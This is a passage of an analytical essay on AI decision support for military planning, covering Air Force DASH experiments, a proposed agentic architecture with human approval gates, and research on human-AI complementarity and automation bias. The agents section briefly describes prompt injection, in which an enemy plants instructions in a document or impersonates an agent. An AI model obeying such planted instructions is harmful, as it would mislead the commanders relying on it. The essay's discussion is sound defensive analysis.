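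Ohlund himself gave most of the caveats in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately chose unfamiliar problems, gave people an hour to solve them and kept them under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The battle managers normally work on classified networks with real performance data, but here they had unclassified approximations. The score of 48 per cent is therefore weak evidence of how a practised staff would do on a problem it knows well.

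The problems were new to both the people and the software, and real wars often present staffs with unfamiliar problems, so the comparison has some value. But it may partly have tested memory. People and software got the same briefing package of about 20 pages, including tables of missiles and jammers with their chances of success. According to Ohlund, people often felt overwhelmed and forgot or misremembered details, whereas "the computer does not forget". A third group of people with a good search tool for those 20 pages would have shown how much of the gap came from memory rather than planning.

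The winning tool also had human help that the score doesn't reflect. Before the test, its developers had standardised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form the software could use. In a war, someone would have to repeat this work whenever the guidance or the data changed, and the comparison of 19 minutes with less than one doesn't include the time it takes.

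The 97 per cent is also the best tool's score, and the best of several scores tends to be partly luck. Suppose six equally good tools each produce viable plans 90 per cent of the time, and the evaluators judge 50 plans from each. The top score will average about 95 per cent. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense reports how many plans were judged, how the other tools scored, or whether the evaluators knew which plans came from software.

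The score also does not show that developers had fixed the weather problem from DASH-2. The simulation could not fully include weather, so the organisers introduced effects such as closed airfields by hand. Ohlund said that his team observed no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output, but remained wary of them.

Generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan in the Air Force's scheme. If software did all 13 steps with 97 per cent accuracy at each, the errors were independent and nobody caught any of them, about 67 per cent of plans would be free of errors (0.97 to the power of 13). People checking between steps would raise that share but slow the process somewhat. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use or could replace human planners on its own.

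Henley reports no score for people working with the software in DASH-3. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, said some of the outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. The Air Force would need to score her finished plans to know whether she had improved the drafts, because a person whose own plans are viable half the time might make a good draft worse.

### Later rounds

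In May 2026 the Air Force ran a larger version called MASH, in which software from different companies handled the three tasks in sequence. In Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Captain Adam Sochia says that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier, but completed five or six in that time with the tool. This describes people working with software, but it is one officer's account, and he had also had a week to practice. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* quotes Ohlund as saying that data analysis was continuing and early trends showed faster decisions, but the article gives no accuracy figures.

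Another round took place in July 2026, going by the date on a photograph in Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*. Henley's fuller account, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, contains no performance figures either. The scenarios included changes to the rules of engagement while the teams were working, which is a harder and more realistic test of whether software can adapt to changes in what the commander will accept.

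The Air Force does not appear to have published a technical report on any of the rounds. Park and colleagues write that security rules and company secrecy leave few public evaluations of complete systems for planning courses of action. Until a report appears, DASH is good evidence that software can draft options very quickly, but weak evidence about the quality of plans that people and software make together.

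### Agents and the approval gate

The DASH tools mostly answered one kind of request. Newer designs use agents, which are programs built on language models. An agent plans a step, queries a database or runs another program, reads the result and then plans the next step. Braga, Barbieri and colleagues (2026) set out such a design for the Brazilian armed forces in *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making*.

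An officer gives a request to a coordinating agent, which splits it into subtasks and passes them to specialised agents. Each agent can use only the data and tools its role requires. For the airfield, one might compare radar detections with intercepted signals while another looks for gaps in sensor coverage and a third proposes responses. The agents also monitor the situation and report significant changes without waiting for a request, which gives them some of the initiative a partner should have. Every recommendation must include its supporting evidence so that the officer can trace it to its sources.

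Braga and colleagues place human approval near the end. Any recommendation that could affect operational or weapon systems has to pass through an approval gate before it takes effect, and the agents may not carry out attacks. Their freedom also depends on the kind of work:

- In administration, they can query and combine non-sensitive data freely, but they produce only reports.
- At the strategic level, they produce analyses and scenarios, and generals and the defence ministry decide.
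- At the operational level, they can propose courses of action, which the operational commander must approve.
- At the tactical level, they can give alerts and suggestions, and any effect on weapons stays under direct human control.

An approval point at the end comes too late to prevent the triage trap, because the options have already narrowed. Suppose the coordinating agent splits "stop the attacks on the airfield" into finding launchers, ranking them and assigning aircraft to strike them. No agent then considers moving the airfield's own aircraft to another base, so the evidence trail can't show that option. A second approval point just after the agent splits up the request would help. The list of subtasks is short, and an officer could add "compare other bases" in a few seconds. The design allows for this because each force is meant to define the points at which approval is mandatory.

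Agents also bring new weaknesses. Braga and colleagues cite research showing that agents get markedly worse on long tasks, as early errors accumulate and they lose earlier information. An enemy could plant instructions in a document that one agent reads, or impersonate an agent to mislead the rest. In some tests on systems without adequate safeguards, attacks of this kind succeeded every time. The design therefore requires every instruction to come from an authenticated source in the chain of command.

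Nobody has yet built or tested the system. Braga and colleagues propose measuring its speed, the quality of its options, how often people override its recommendations, and how long they take to approve them in a future trial during a simulated exercise. None of the published DASH results includes an override rate. An override rate near zero would be hard to interpret on its own, since the recommendations could be excellent or officers could have stopped reading them.

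### Responsibility and partner language

In *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?*, Evans, Robbins and Bryson (2023) object to the language of partnership. They argue that collaboration assumes parties of similar status who can each act intentionally and bear moral responsibility. An AI system is a product that a company or government has designed for its own purposes. Calling it a co-worker wrongly suggests that it is a peer and draws attention away from the people who built it and profit from it.

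Military planning partly supports this argument. Suppose a plan sends a tanker aircraft within range of an air-defence battery because an engineer left that type of battery out of the threat data. If an inquiry concludes that "the human-machine team" made an error, it assigns part of the blame to a program that can't be held responsible, and it may never identify the engineer. Air Force officials already speak of "digital teammates" and "machine teammates". The headline that AI outperformed human planners likewise omits the developers who spent time preparing the winning tool's data.

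Engineers can reply that "team player" describes how software should behave and implies nothing about the software's moral status. Klein and colleagues argue against making automation so unobtrusive that people barely notice it. They want people to think of it as an agent in the activity, because a pilot who asks what the flight computer is trying to do and what it will do next is better prepared for its behaviour. People also work closely with partners that are not their equals. For example, armies breed and train dogs to find explosives. Handlers call these dogs partners, but nobody holds a dog responsible for missing a mine.

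The reply works well for predictability and directability, which engineers can build and test without deciding what the software is. It works less well for the Basic Compact. Klein and colleagues say that an agent must "understand" and accept the team's goals, but when a program accepts a goal, the commander has nobody to hold to it. The supplier and the officers who put the software into service can make that commitment. A force could keep the engineering and remove the ambiguity by writing each condition as somebody's duty. For example, the supplier must make the software give a warning when it cannot meet a limit in the commander's order.

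### Telling a partner from a good tool

The word "partner" would be easier to defend if the partnership model predicted something that the tool model does not. The two models' predictions should differ when the software uses information about the person. An unprompted warning isn't enough to distinguish them, because a tool can also raise an alert when a number crosses a threshold.

An experimenter could give two groups of officers different versions of a planning program, both with the same data and the same analysis of the enemy. The first version would raise alerts at fixed thresholds. The second would estimate from an officer's work what she intends and what she has already noticed, and choose its alerts accordingly. If partnership adds something, the second group should produce better plans.

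The model also predicts that a flexible split of work will beat a fixed one when the situation changes halfway through, such as when missiles hit a second airfield. The fixed split could well do better, though, because it is more predictable. In another test, an officer would work with an adaptive program for a month, and then the program would be replaced with a fresh copy. The officer would keep what she had learned about the software, so any drop in performance would measure how much its adaptation to her had helped.

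Partnerships should also fail in a way that tools do not. A tool fails when it gives a wrong answer or when someone misuses a right one. When people and software can pass tasks back and forth, a plan can also fail because an officer assumed the software was checking the fuel when the software had left that check to her. If investigators never found accidents of this kind, it would suggest that forces were still using the software as a tool, even if they called it a partner.

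The tool model is enough to explain the DASH results published so far. In DASH-2, a task appeared in the system, the software returned a ranked list, and a battle manager chose from it. Nguyen called the AI "a helpful tool", and Sochia also called it "the tool". Ohlund says that future rounds will include ambiguous problems in which people must weigh trade-offs and decide without a perfect answer. The staff and the software would then have to settle the plan's purpose before ranking any options, so those rounds would be a good place to try the comparison between the two versions.

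## When a person and an algorithm together do better than either

The Air Force published no DASH-3 score for people and software working together. A person who checks the software's output can catch its mistakes, but she may still do worse than the software alone if she overrules it too often when it is right.

Suppose a detector classifies 90 out of 100 vehicles correctly, an analyst classifies 80 correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. The analyst will correctly classify 8 of the 10 vehicles that the detector gets wrong, and misclassify 18 of the 90 that it gets right. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) calls the first group the "opportunity" and the second the "risk". If she overrules the detector whenever they disagree, she corrects 8 labels and introduces 18 errors, so the final score is 80, the same as if she had worked alone. If she never overrules it, the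 score stays at 90. Her check raises accuracy only if she has some way to tell which of the 26 disagreements are the 8 that the detector got wrong.

The 2 vehicles that the person and the algorithm both get wrong stay wrong in either case. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) compares ways to combine two judgements and states this as a formal condition. If a rule accepts every answer on which the two agree, it can change the outcome only where they disagree.

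### Sensitivity

A force could instead require both the detector and the analyst to classify a vehicle as a launcher before treating it as a target. This mistakes fewer lorries for launchers but also misses more real launchers, so it isn't obvious whether the pair has become better at telling them apart or only more cautious.

Signal detection theory separates the two. As Jones (2016), in *A tutorial on cue combination and Signal Detection Theory*, explains it, each look at an object produces some amount of evidence, which can be treated as a score. Launchers score higher than lorries on average, but noise moves every score up or down, so the two groups overlap. The observer says "launcher" when the score passes a cut-off. Sensitivity, or d-prime, is the gap between the two averages, measured in standard deviations of the noise. It can be calculated from the hit rate (the share of launchers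 flagged) and the false-alarm rate (the share of lorries flagged):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. A detector that flags 84 per cent of launchers and 16 per cent of lorries has a sensitivity of about 1 − (−1) = 2. If engineers raise its cut-off so that it flags 50 per cent of launchers and 2.3 per cent of lorries, it flags fewer of both, but its sensitivity is still about 0 − (−2) = 2, so it is no better at telling them apart.

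Suppose an analyst with a sensitivity of 1 joins the detector. At a neutral cut-off, she flags 69 per cent of launchers and 31 per cent of lorries, and her errors are independent of the detector's. If there are 1,000 of each vehicle and the force counts a vehicle as a launcher only when both flag it, 582 launchers and 49 lorries get through. The combined sensitivity is 1.86, lower than the detector's own. Without the analyst, engineers could have raised the detector's cut-off until it let through only 49 lorries, and it would have kept 635 launchers. Jones warns that merging two yes-or-no answers can do worse than using the better source alone.

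The yes-or-no format is to blame. It gives the analyst a full veto even when she is barely sure, and it treats a near-certain detection like a marginal one. If both give graded scores and the force weights them in the best way, the combined sensitivity d depends on the two separate sensitivities, d1 and d2, and on r, the correlation between their errors:

d² = (d1² + d2² − 2r·d1·d2) / (1 − r²)

The correlation r is high if the lorries that the detector scores too high tend to get too high a score from the analyst as well. With d1 = 2 and d2 = 1, independent errors (r = 0) give d² = 4 + 1 = 5, so d is 2.24. At the same 49 false alarms, the pair would keep 719 launchers. With r = 0.5, the numerator is 4 + 1 − 2 = 3 and the denominator is 0.75, so d² is 4 and the analyst adds nothing to the detector's own d of 2.

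| Error correlation r | Combined sensitivity | Vehicles classified correctly, neutral cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 3.06 | 93.7% |
| 0 | 2.24 | 86.8% |
| 0.25 | 2.07 | 84.9% |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 84.1% |

Rearranging the formula shows why the gain disappears at 0.5:

d² = d1² + (d2 − r·d1)² / (1 − r²)

The last term is the analyst's contribution. If her score were only a noisy copy of the detector's, her sensitivity would be r·d1. With r at 0.5 and d1 at 2, that is 1, which is exactly what she has. (Above 0.5 the formula shows a gain again, but only if the force counts her "yes" as a reason to doubt the detector's, and it is hard to imagine a headquarters doing that.)

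The formula assumes bell-shaped noise and ideal weights, so real pairs will usually do worse. Even under these assumptions, a weaker partner with independent errors raises a good detector's share of correct classifications by less than three percentage points. The large gain in the table requires negatively correlated errors, meaning that the analyst's score tends to be too low when the detector's is too high. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) shows that negatively correlated errors allow a decision-maker to guarantee an improvement, even when she is unsure how good the information is.

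Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* that above a certain error correlation, no rule for combining answers and confidence can beat the better member of the pair. Their threshold is exact only for members of similar ability who do little better than guessing. It is also hard to reconcile with the formula above, in which two equal observers always gain something unless r is 1. For example, two observers with a sensitivity of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 still reach a combined sensitivity of 1.05. The result also does not cover discussion in which the partners arrive at an answer that neither had at the start.

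### Shared data and shared screens

An analyst and a detector that use the same video are likely to make some of the same mistakes. A load of pipes under a tarpaulin looks like a missile to both of them, and if the camera misses the cab of a lorry, neither has that evidence. The detector may also have been trained on pictures that analysts labelled, in which case it will repeat mistakes that analysts tend to make. To make their errors less correlated, the analyst needs information the detector lacks, such as a radio intercept or a report from someone who drove past.

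Showing the analyst the detector's output on her screen further raises the correlation between her errors and the detector's, because once a yellow box appears round the vehicle, she is no longer judging an unmarked picture. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* points out that this can happen without any change in her overall accuracy. In the first example, she was right about 72 of the detector's 90 correct labels and 8 of its 10 mistakes. If she is right about 76 of the 90 and 4 of the 10 with the boxes on screen, she still scores 80, so a test of her accuracy alone would show no effect, even though she could catch only half as many of the detector's mistakes as before.

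The analyst may also count the same evidence twice. Suppose a launcher and a lorry are equally likely at first, and a radio intercept raises the odds of a launcher to 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. The analyst has read the intercept, and the software has used it too in reporting 80 per cent. If she treats the software's report as separate confirmation, she multiplies the odds again and gets 16 to 1, or 94 per cent. Under the earlier strike rule, a wrong strike is nine times as bad as a right one is good, so she should attack only if the probability of a launcher is above 90 per cent. She would therefore attack when the evidence supports only 80 per cent.

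Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model this error and find that the right arrangement depends on how much of the machine's information the person already has. When the overlap is small, the machine's advice helps her until the machine is good enough to do better alone. With a moderate overlap, advice from a weak machine makes her decisions worse, so the organisation should withhold it until the machine improves. With a large overlap, the machine should never advise her. She should decide alone until the machine is strong, and then it should decide alone.

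People sometimes learn to discount shared evidence, contrary to the model's assumption. In *Normative evidence weighing and accumulation in correlated environments*, people watched pairs of stars appear on a screen and judged whether the source was on the left or the right. They allowed for the correlation within the pairs almost correctly. But they saw a new pair every 0.2 seconds, so they had many chances to notice the pattern. An analyst who gets one fused report on one vehicle has much less to learn from.

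### The machine advises and a person decides

Maven and most other military decision-support systems leave the decision to a person. This arrangement is easy to set up and puts one person clearly in charge. It improves on the software alone only if that person knows when to overrule the software.

In an experiment with three tasks, whether people and an AI did better together than either did alone depended on the task. The AI was right 73 per cent of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying pictures of birds, and participants used the same interface for both. With the reviews, people scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI's advice, which was still worse than the AI alone. With the birds, people scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with advice, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) discuss these results in *When Are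 Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* and suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

A confidence score can help an analyst choose which of the 26 disagreements to pursue, but not if the detector reports 90 per cent for everything. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), participants got advice from AIs that were each correct 66 per cent of the time but differed in how well their stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Participants were more likely to outperform both the AI and their own unaided score when the AI's confidence separated them better.

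The workflow fails when the person is much worse at the task than the software, or when the advice replaces her judgement instead of adding to it. The next section covers experiments on how readily people follow or refuse advice.

### Both judge separately

The force can keep the analyst's errors independent of the detector's by hiding the detector's answer until she has recorded her own. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) test a simple version of this in *The hybrid confirmation tree*. A person and a machine each decide without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. At least one person has therefore always backed the final decision.

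Suppose each person and the machine are right 80 per cent of the time, independently of one another. One person and the machine agree on the right answer in 64 per cent of cases and on the wrong one in 4 per cent. A second person settles the remaining 32 per cent and gets four-fifths of them right, which brings the total to 89.6 per cent. A majority vote of three people would be equally accurate, but even if the third person voted only to break a tie, it would need an average of 2.32 human judgements per case, compared with 1.32 when the machine replaces one of the people.

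Berger and colleagues applied the method to six existing sets of human and machine decisions: two on skin cancer, two on geopolitical forecasting, one on deepfake videos and one on whether offenders would be rearrested. It beat the three-person vote by up to 10 percentage points and needed 28 to 44 per cent fewer human judgements. Part of the advantage is that people tend to share mistakes with other people more often than with a machine. The forecasting data are the closest to intelligence work, but nobody ran the method live on any of the six sets.

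The tree works best when the person and the machine are about equally good. If the machine is right 95 per cent of the time and people are right 80 per cent of the time, the tree scores 94.4 per cent, slightly below the machine alone. Agreement also means little if both had the same bad picture. Someone still has to judge every case from scratch. At three minutes each, the 10,000 vehicles in the earlier search example would take 500 hours, so the detector would have saved no labour. The procedure suits a short list of nominated targets much better than a first search.

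### The machine passes on the hard cases

In the third workflow, the machine settles clear cases by itself and sends the others to a person. Computer scientists call this learning to defer. The usual rule goes back to C. K. Chow's work of 1970, and Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, restate it for a machine backed by an expert. In words, the rule is to pass a case on when

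the machine's expected loss > the person's expected loss + the cost of delay

Suppose software sorts vehicles into targets and non-targets. Leaving out a launcher counts as a loss of 1, listing a harmless vehicle as a loss of 9, and the delay from sending a case to an analyst as a loss of 0.10. The software picks the label with the lower expected loss. If it estimates a 0.60 probability that a vehicle is a launcher, leaving the vehicle out has an expected loss of 0.60 and listing it has one of 0.40 × 9 = 3.60, so the software leaves it out. The analyst's losses below are invented, but a force could estimate them from her record on similar cases.

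| Vehicle | Probability of launcher | Software's expected loss | Analyst's expected loss plus delay | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timber lorry in the open | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 + 0.10 = 0.11 | Software |
| Covered load, clear picture | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40 | Analyst |
| Covered load, thick fog | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.55 + 0.10 = 0.65 | Software |
| Launcher with its missile visible | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15 | Software |

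The software is equally uncertain about the two covered loads, but only one is worth the analyst's time, because she can't see through fog either. A rule that sent her every case below some level of machine confidence would include both. For the vehicle in fog, the force needs a different sensor more than another opinion.

Because the penalty for delay rises as a battle speeds up, the rule sends people fewer cases, even though they are no worse at judging them. If the launchers are about to move and the penalty rises from 0.10 to 0.40, the analyst's total for the second vehicle becomes 0.70, and the software decides that case too. In the last row, the software also lists a target without anyone looking. A force that wants a person to see every target could send the analyst every vehicle the software would list, and apply the rule only to those it would leave out.

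This workflow is the most efficient of the three when its estimates are right, but it fails badly when they are wrong. A detector in unfamiliar terrain may misclassify a disguised launcher with high confidence and so never pass it to an analyst who might disagree. Soen and colleagues note that simple rules based on the machine's scores can fail under this kind of change, or when experts are specialised. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) adds the risks of relying too much on imperfect experts and leaving accountability unclear.

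The analyst's side of the rule is also less stable than it looks, because her past record probably comes from a mixture of easy and hard cases at a normal pace. Once the software has removed the easy ones, her queue consists entirely of covered loads and bad angles, and her error rate may rise just because the queue is long. She also sees fewer ordinary lorries, which may make her worse at recognising an odd one.

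### Results across experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 paper in Nature Human Behaviour is the main summary of how people and AI perform together. They pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The results are in standard deviations, so experiments with different scoring can be averaged together. A negative number means the combination did worse than the better of the two alone.

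| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Deciding between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating something open-ended | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| People better alone | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The combinations did much better than people alone, by 0.64. So the AI usually helped the person, but where the AI was stronger, the person usually made its results worse. Using the better scorer as the baseline is slightly unfair to the combinations, since the better scorer in any one experiment is partly the luckier one, but luck is unlikely to explain a difference as large as that between the last two rows.

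Those two rows are the most informative because the sensitivity formula doesn't predict their results. The formula treats the person and the AI alike, and with ideal weights the combination never does worse than the better of the two. The losses must therefore come from how people used the advice. In more than 95 per cent of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice.

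The result for tasks that involve creating something is weaker than it often sounds, because it rests on only 34 of the 370 measurements and, taken alone, could be zero. But the difference between creating and deciding is statistically significant. That is somewhat encouraging for drafting courses of action, where a person can keep the good parts of a plan and rewrite the rest, and less so for approving or rejecting a target.

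Later work has mostly confirmed the average. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the first study. Combinations beat people alone by 0.53 and fell short of the better partner by 0.35, though only 171 of the 1,955 measurements allowed the second comparison. The pattern was the same as in the first study even though the AI was much stronger. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the three researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so individual figures may contain errors.

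Both studies suggest that dividing the work may help. In 2024, only three experiments had given people and AI separate subtasks, too few to support a conclusion. By 2026 there were more, and experiments with some division of labour had better results than those without, whether the comparison was with people alone or with the better of the two partners. This is a correlation across very different experiments, so researchers may have chosen to divide the tasks that suited it.

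The averages may also understate what trained people could achieve. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 study found no overall loss or gain in experiments from 2022 and 2023 alone. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the study's 74 papers and found that most gave participants little chance to learn. It found tentative evidence that combined results were better when people were told how their decisions had turned out.

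### From civilian tasks to military ones

The published DASH results cannot show whether military staffs fit this pattern. Showing that people and software do better together than either does alone requires scores for all three cases, and the Air Force has not published all three for any round.

The arithmetic of correlated errors applies to an image analyst as much as to a radiologist, but the averages measured in civilian experiments carry over less well. Many participants were crowdworkers paid to do a short online task, and the 2026 study found that crowdworkers gained less from AI than other people did, so trained analysts may do better. However, nobody in a hotel-review experiment is trying to fool the detector, whereas enemy decoys could make the software less accurate than the analyst. The civilian data favour combining the two when the person is better than the software, but the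 analyst benefits only if she realises that the software has become less accurate than she is.

Feedback is a more serious obstacle. A participant in an experiment can learn the right answer a second after responding. Analysts may find out what a vehicle was if the force strikes it and can examine the wreck, but they seldom find out whether a vehicle they dismissed was a launcher, so they have little chance to learn from missing one.

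The right comparison also depends on whether full automation is allowed. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that where law, ethics or safety rules it out, the useful question is whether the combination beats a person alone. If a commander must approve a strike, the relevant civilian figure is therefore the gain of 0.64, and the shortfall against AI alone is not a reason to remove her. Nothing prevents the sorting of spare-parts orders from being automated, so the shortfall there is a good reason to ask what the human check is for.

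A force could measure much of this itself. Its analysts could judge test footage of known vehicles, first without the detector's boxes and then with them, and engineers could use the answers to calculate both sensitivities and the correlation. A demonstration with a dozen targets would be too small. Jones estimates that distinguishing between two simple ways of combining evidence takes at least 400 trials with one observer, or 50 each with seven.

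## How people take or refuse a machine's advice

A force can use test footage to measure how often its analysts and its detector are right, but not to learn what an analyst will do when she and the detector disagree. In the earlier example of 100 vehicles, they disagree about 26, and the detector is right about 18 of those. An analyst who can't tell the 18 from the other 8 should accept the detector's answer every time. She will follow wrong advice 8 times, but that doesn't mean she relied on the detector too much.

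Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. People show it by following wrong advice (an error of commission) or by missing something the machine did not flag (an error of omission). Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake, rejecting a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than the alternative. One bad outcome is not evidence of either, because both are patterns in how a person treats the machine over many cases.

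### Why people over-rely and why they refuse

Automation bias probably begins as a sensible way to save effort. If a detector has been right a hundred times in a row, another check seems unlikely to find a mistake. More reliable machines can therefore make the problem worse. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more errors from automation bias when the automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. People also rely more on the machine when a task is difficult, time is short or they lack confidence in their own ability.

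People refuse a machine's advice for different reasons. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had watched a forecasting model make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when they had also seen it beat a human forecaster. People also refuse advice because they are confident in their own answer. Blame may matter too, since Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcomes are the same. An officer who ignores a correct warning may therefore get into less trouble than one who acts on a false warning.

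Some refusals that look like aversion to algorithms are judgements about the consequences of being wrong. A commander who requires a score of at least 0.90 to strike may hold fire at 0.85 while fully trusting the score.

Automation bias and aversion have different causes, so a remedy for automation bias may do nothing for aversion or may make it worse. The table shows three hypothetical ways the analyst might handle her 26 disagreements with the detector. She and the detector are both right about another 72 vehicles.

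| | Correct advice accepted (of 18) | Wrong advice accepted (of 8) | Vehicles classified correctly (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 12 | 6 | 86 |
| After a general warning about AI errors | 6 | 3 | 83 |
| After learning when this detector fails | 12 | 2 | 90 |

The general warning halves the number of times she follows wrong advice, but her results get worse because she also refuses more correct advice. In signal detection terms, the warning has only raised her cut-off for accepting advice. Learning when the detector fails, such as in fog, makes her better at telling correct advice from wrong, but she still refuses a third of the correct advice, as she did before.

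### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including China, Russia, Japan and the United States. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. They practised on five pictures with feedback, then identified ten more under time limits of 10 or 7 seconds, with some of the aircraft's features hidden.

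After most answers, a supposed team member gave advice, and the participant could then change the answer. The experimenters varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still going through them. They also chose at random whether the advice was right.

People changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. Random advice on a two-way choice contradicts a person about half the time, so people changed their answers in up to 46 per cent of the cases where the adviser disagreed with them. They did so most often when the adviser was a well-tested human, but when the adviser was still in training, they did so more often for an AI than for a human.

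Horowitz and Kahn's main finding concerns experience with AI, which they scored from each participant's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and use of it. In their model, the chance of changing an answer after AI advice is 20 per cent for people with the lowest scores, rises to a peak of 25 per cent, then falls to 16 per cent for those with the highest. They interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On this reading, complete beginners distrust AI, people with slight knowledge trust it too much, and experts are more balanced.

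The curve is weaker evidence for this than it looks. It combines changes after right advice with changes after wrong advice, so a lower rate of change is not necessarily better. The top end of the curve is also based on few people. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 25 of about 9,000 answered both knowledge questions perfectly.

Another result in the same study supports the idea better. For participants who had done badly during practice, Horowitz and Kahn compared changes that corrected a mistake with changes that introduced one. The share that were corrections rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as experience with AI increased. This suggests that experience helped people choose when to take the advice.

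### Cadets and civilians

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. They measured errors only in the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the visible features against a guide.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
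|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as refusing correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The first and last percentages for wrong advice differ mainly because the first is a share of all rounds and the last is a share of only the rounds with wrong advice, which were about half of the cadets' 516. In rounds with wrong advice, the cadets followed it in 20 of 258 (7.8 per cent) and the civilians in 143 of 796 (18.0 per cent). The regression behind the last row also adjusts for practice scores, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex, which accounts for the small remaining difference. On either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians.

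The refusal figures are much less informative because they appear to include rounds in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, with AI advice in four-ninths of them. That makes about 524 rounds with advice, close to the 516 in the table. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, heard the same answer from the AI and kept it would therefore count as having refused correct advice.

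Only about half the advice was correct, so the refusal rate on this measure can't exceed about 50 per cent, and both groups are near that limit. The figures therefore don't establish Kahn and colleagues' conclusions that cadets and civilians were similarly averse to algorithms and that aversion was more common than automation bias. A fair test would count only the rounds in which a participant's first answer was wrong and the AI's was right.

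The same problem probably makes the cadets seem less resistant to wrong advice than they were. Wrong advice can only mislead someone whose first answer was right, and the cadets got 77 per cent right in practice, compared with 52 per cent for the civilians. The cadets therefore had more right answers to abandon, but they abandoned fewer after wrong advice.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's education may explain the difference, though they say they can't prove it. The cadets knew more about AI, but neither AI background nor practice scores predicted errors once the regression controlled for whether someone was a cadet or a civilian. The cause could equally be the kind of person West Point admits, or a habit of checking the guide. The civilians also took the survey in 2022, before chatbots became common, while the cadets took it in 2025.

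The experiment's design limits the result further. Nobody's life depended on the answers, and the cadets' reward was a bonus worth 0.1 per cent of the course's points. The experiment did not test whether people notice a target the machine has missed. The participants were also cadets, and an officer with 15 years of service might be more sceptical of a new system or more used to trusting equipment.

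### Simulated decisions to kill

People deferred to the advice far more often when they had nothing to check it against. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed participants eight images for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded participants that mistakes could kill children but did not tell them that the robot's opinions were random.

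In a laboratory experiment with 135 people, participants reversed 58.3 per cent of their identifications when a robot disagreed. In an online version with 423 people, they reversed 67.3 per cent. Their first answers had been right 72.1 per cent of the time in the laboratory and 65.0 per cent online. After a disagreement, accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent in the laboratory and 41.3 per cent online, the latter below chance. The robot disagreed in half the trials, so its advice lowered overall accuracy by about 9 percentage points in the laboratory and 12 online.

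The robot's appearance made little difference. Online participants reversed 67.9 per cent of their answers when a humanoid robot disagreed and 65.1 per cent when a plain machine showed its opinion in a text box. Their confidence mattered more. Participants who kept their answers had rated it at about 66 out of 100, and those who changed them had rated it at about 50.

Holbrook and colleagues see this as a strong tendency to overtrust AI, partly because the robot had introduced itself as fallible and then disagreed with participants half the time. But participants had little chance to discover that it was useless. A robot that was right as often as the laboratory participants, with unrelated mistakes, would have disagreed with them about 40 per cent of the time, or roughly five times in 12 trials instead of six. Nobody told participants whether their answers were right, so they could not learn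 from results either.

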